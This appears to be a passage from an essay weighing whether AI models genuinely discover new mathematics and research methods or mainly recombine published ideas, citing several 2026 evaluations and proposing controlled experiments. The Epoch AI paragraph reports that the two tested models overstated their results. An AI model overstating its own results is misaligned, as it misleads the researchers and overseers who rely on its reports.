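The search for elliptic curves of high rank gives some support to Szabo. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and similar steps give infinitely many more solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce all the rest, apart from finitely many exceptions, and it is 1 for this curve.

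Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28 in 2006, and the record took until 2024 to reach 29. AI-assisted searches then raised it to 32 in about three months, between August and November 2026, according to Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. But the searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have a limit.

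Epoch AI ran a more controlled test of originality in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was their own.

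In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results, so programming was evidently not the main obstacle.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a related skill by having Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and draw conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, which were selected for each task from those of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best expert attempts only about three and a half months before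 reaching Opus 5.5's score.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment and still not think of a new method. The two failures also come from small samples, with one training method in Epoch AI's test and two questions in the other. Because models' skills are improving so quickly, the failures are weak evidence about what models will fail at in a year. Still, these were the most direct tests of whether models could produce an original idea, and the models did badly.

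### Better discoverers, or better readers?

One could conclude that general models are now better at discovery than specialists. Specialists had years to combine the published ideas behind these results, but a model did it first. No single expert could have worked on even a tenth of the problems in OpenAI's October release. With the elliptic-curve seeds, human searchers had a misleading lead, and the model found a better one.

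But the models may succeed mainly because they have read what specialists wrote. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba supplied the method for Navier–Stokes, Elkies the technique for high ranks, and Morrison and others the lasagna modules. When Epoch AI withheld the human idea, the models mostly failed. In this view, Szabo was right that specialists produce the knowledge, but he underestimated how much a newcomer could do with it.

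Human mathematicians also combine other people's ideas, so recombination is still discovery. The supply of useful combinations could last for years, even if models never invented a method of their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics has 10,000 published methods and each field uses 300 of them, with no overlap. There are about 50 million pairs of methods. Specialists in one field know both methods in about 45,000 of those pairs, and all the fields together cover only 3%. A model that has read everything could try the other 97%. Most pairs would be useless, but Lean makes it easy to reject a bad proof.

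The second explanation fits the largest results better, since someone can name the human method the AI used for each. It fits the Jacobian counterexample and the seeds less well. Szabo's forecast of a handful of new results fails under either explanation, at least in mathematics, but the two lead to different expectations in other fields. If models depend on published methods, they should discover much less where the important knowledge is unpublished or nobody has yet had the right idea.

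### An experiment to separate them

A challenge called First Proof suggests how to test this. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that experts contributed ten research problems from their own work, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. A larger version could use 200 results that experts have proved but not yet published. Before anyone saw an AI's attempt, a separate panel would sort the problems into 100 whose proofs combine published ideas and 100 whose proofs need a new idea. A general model and experts from neighbouring fields would then try them all with the same tools and time.

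The model has to be compared with human experts, because new ideas are hard for everyone. Suppose the model solves 60 problems that require combining published ideas and 10 that require a new idea. If the experts solve 30 and 5, the model solves twice as many of each kind, which gives no reason to think it depends more on published ideas than they do. If the experts solve 30 and 20, the model is better than they are at combining published ideas but worse at coming up with new ones.

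A more expensive experiment would test one discovery directly. Developers could train two identical models on text from before 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa finished his dissertation, and give only one of them the dissertation and his later papers with Córdoba. Both would then work on Navier–Stokes with the same number of agents. If both failed, the older training data might have made them too weak. If only the model with the papers succeeded, that would be strong evidence that it needed the specialists' method. If the model without them also succeeded, it would have found that method, or a different one, for itself.
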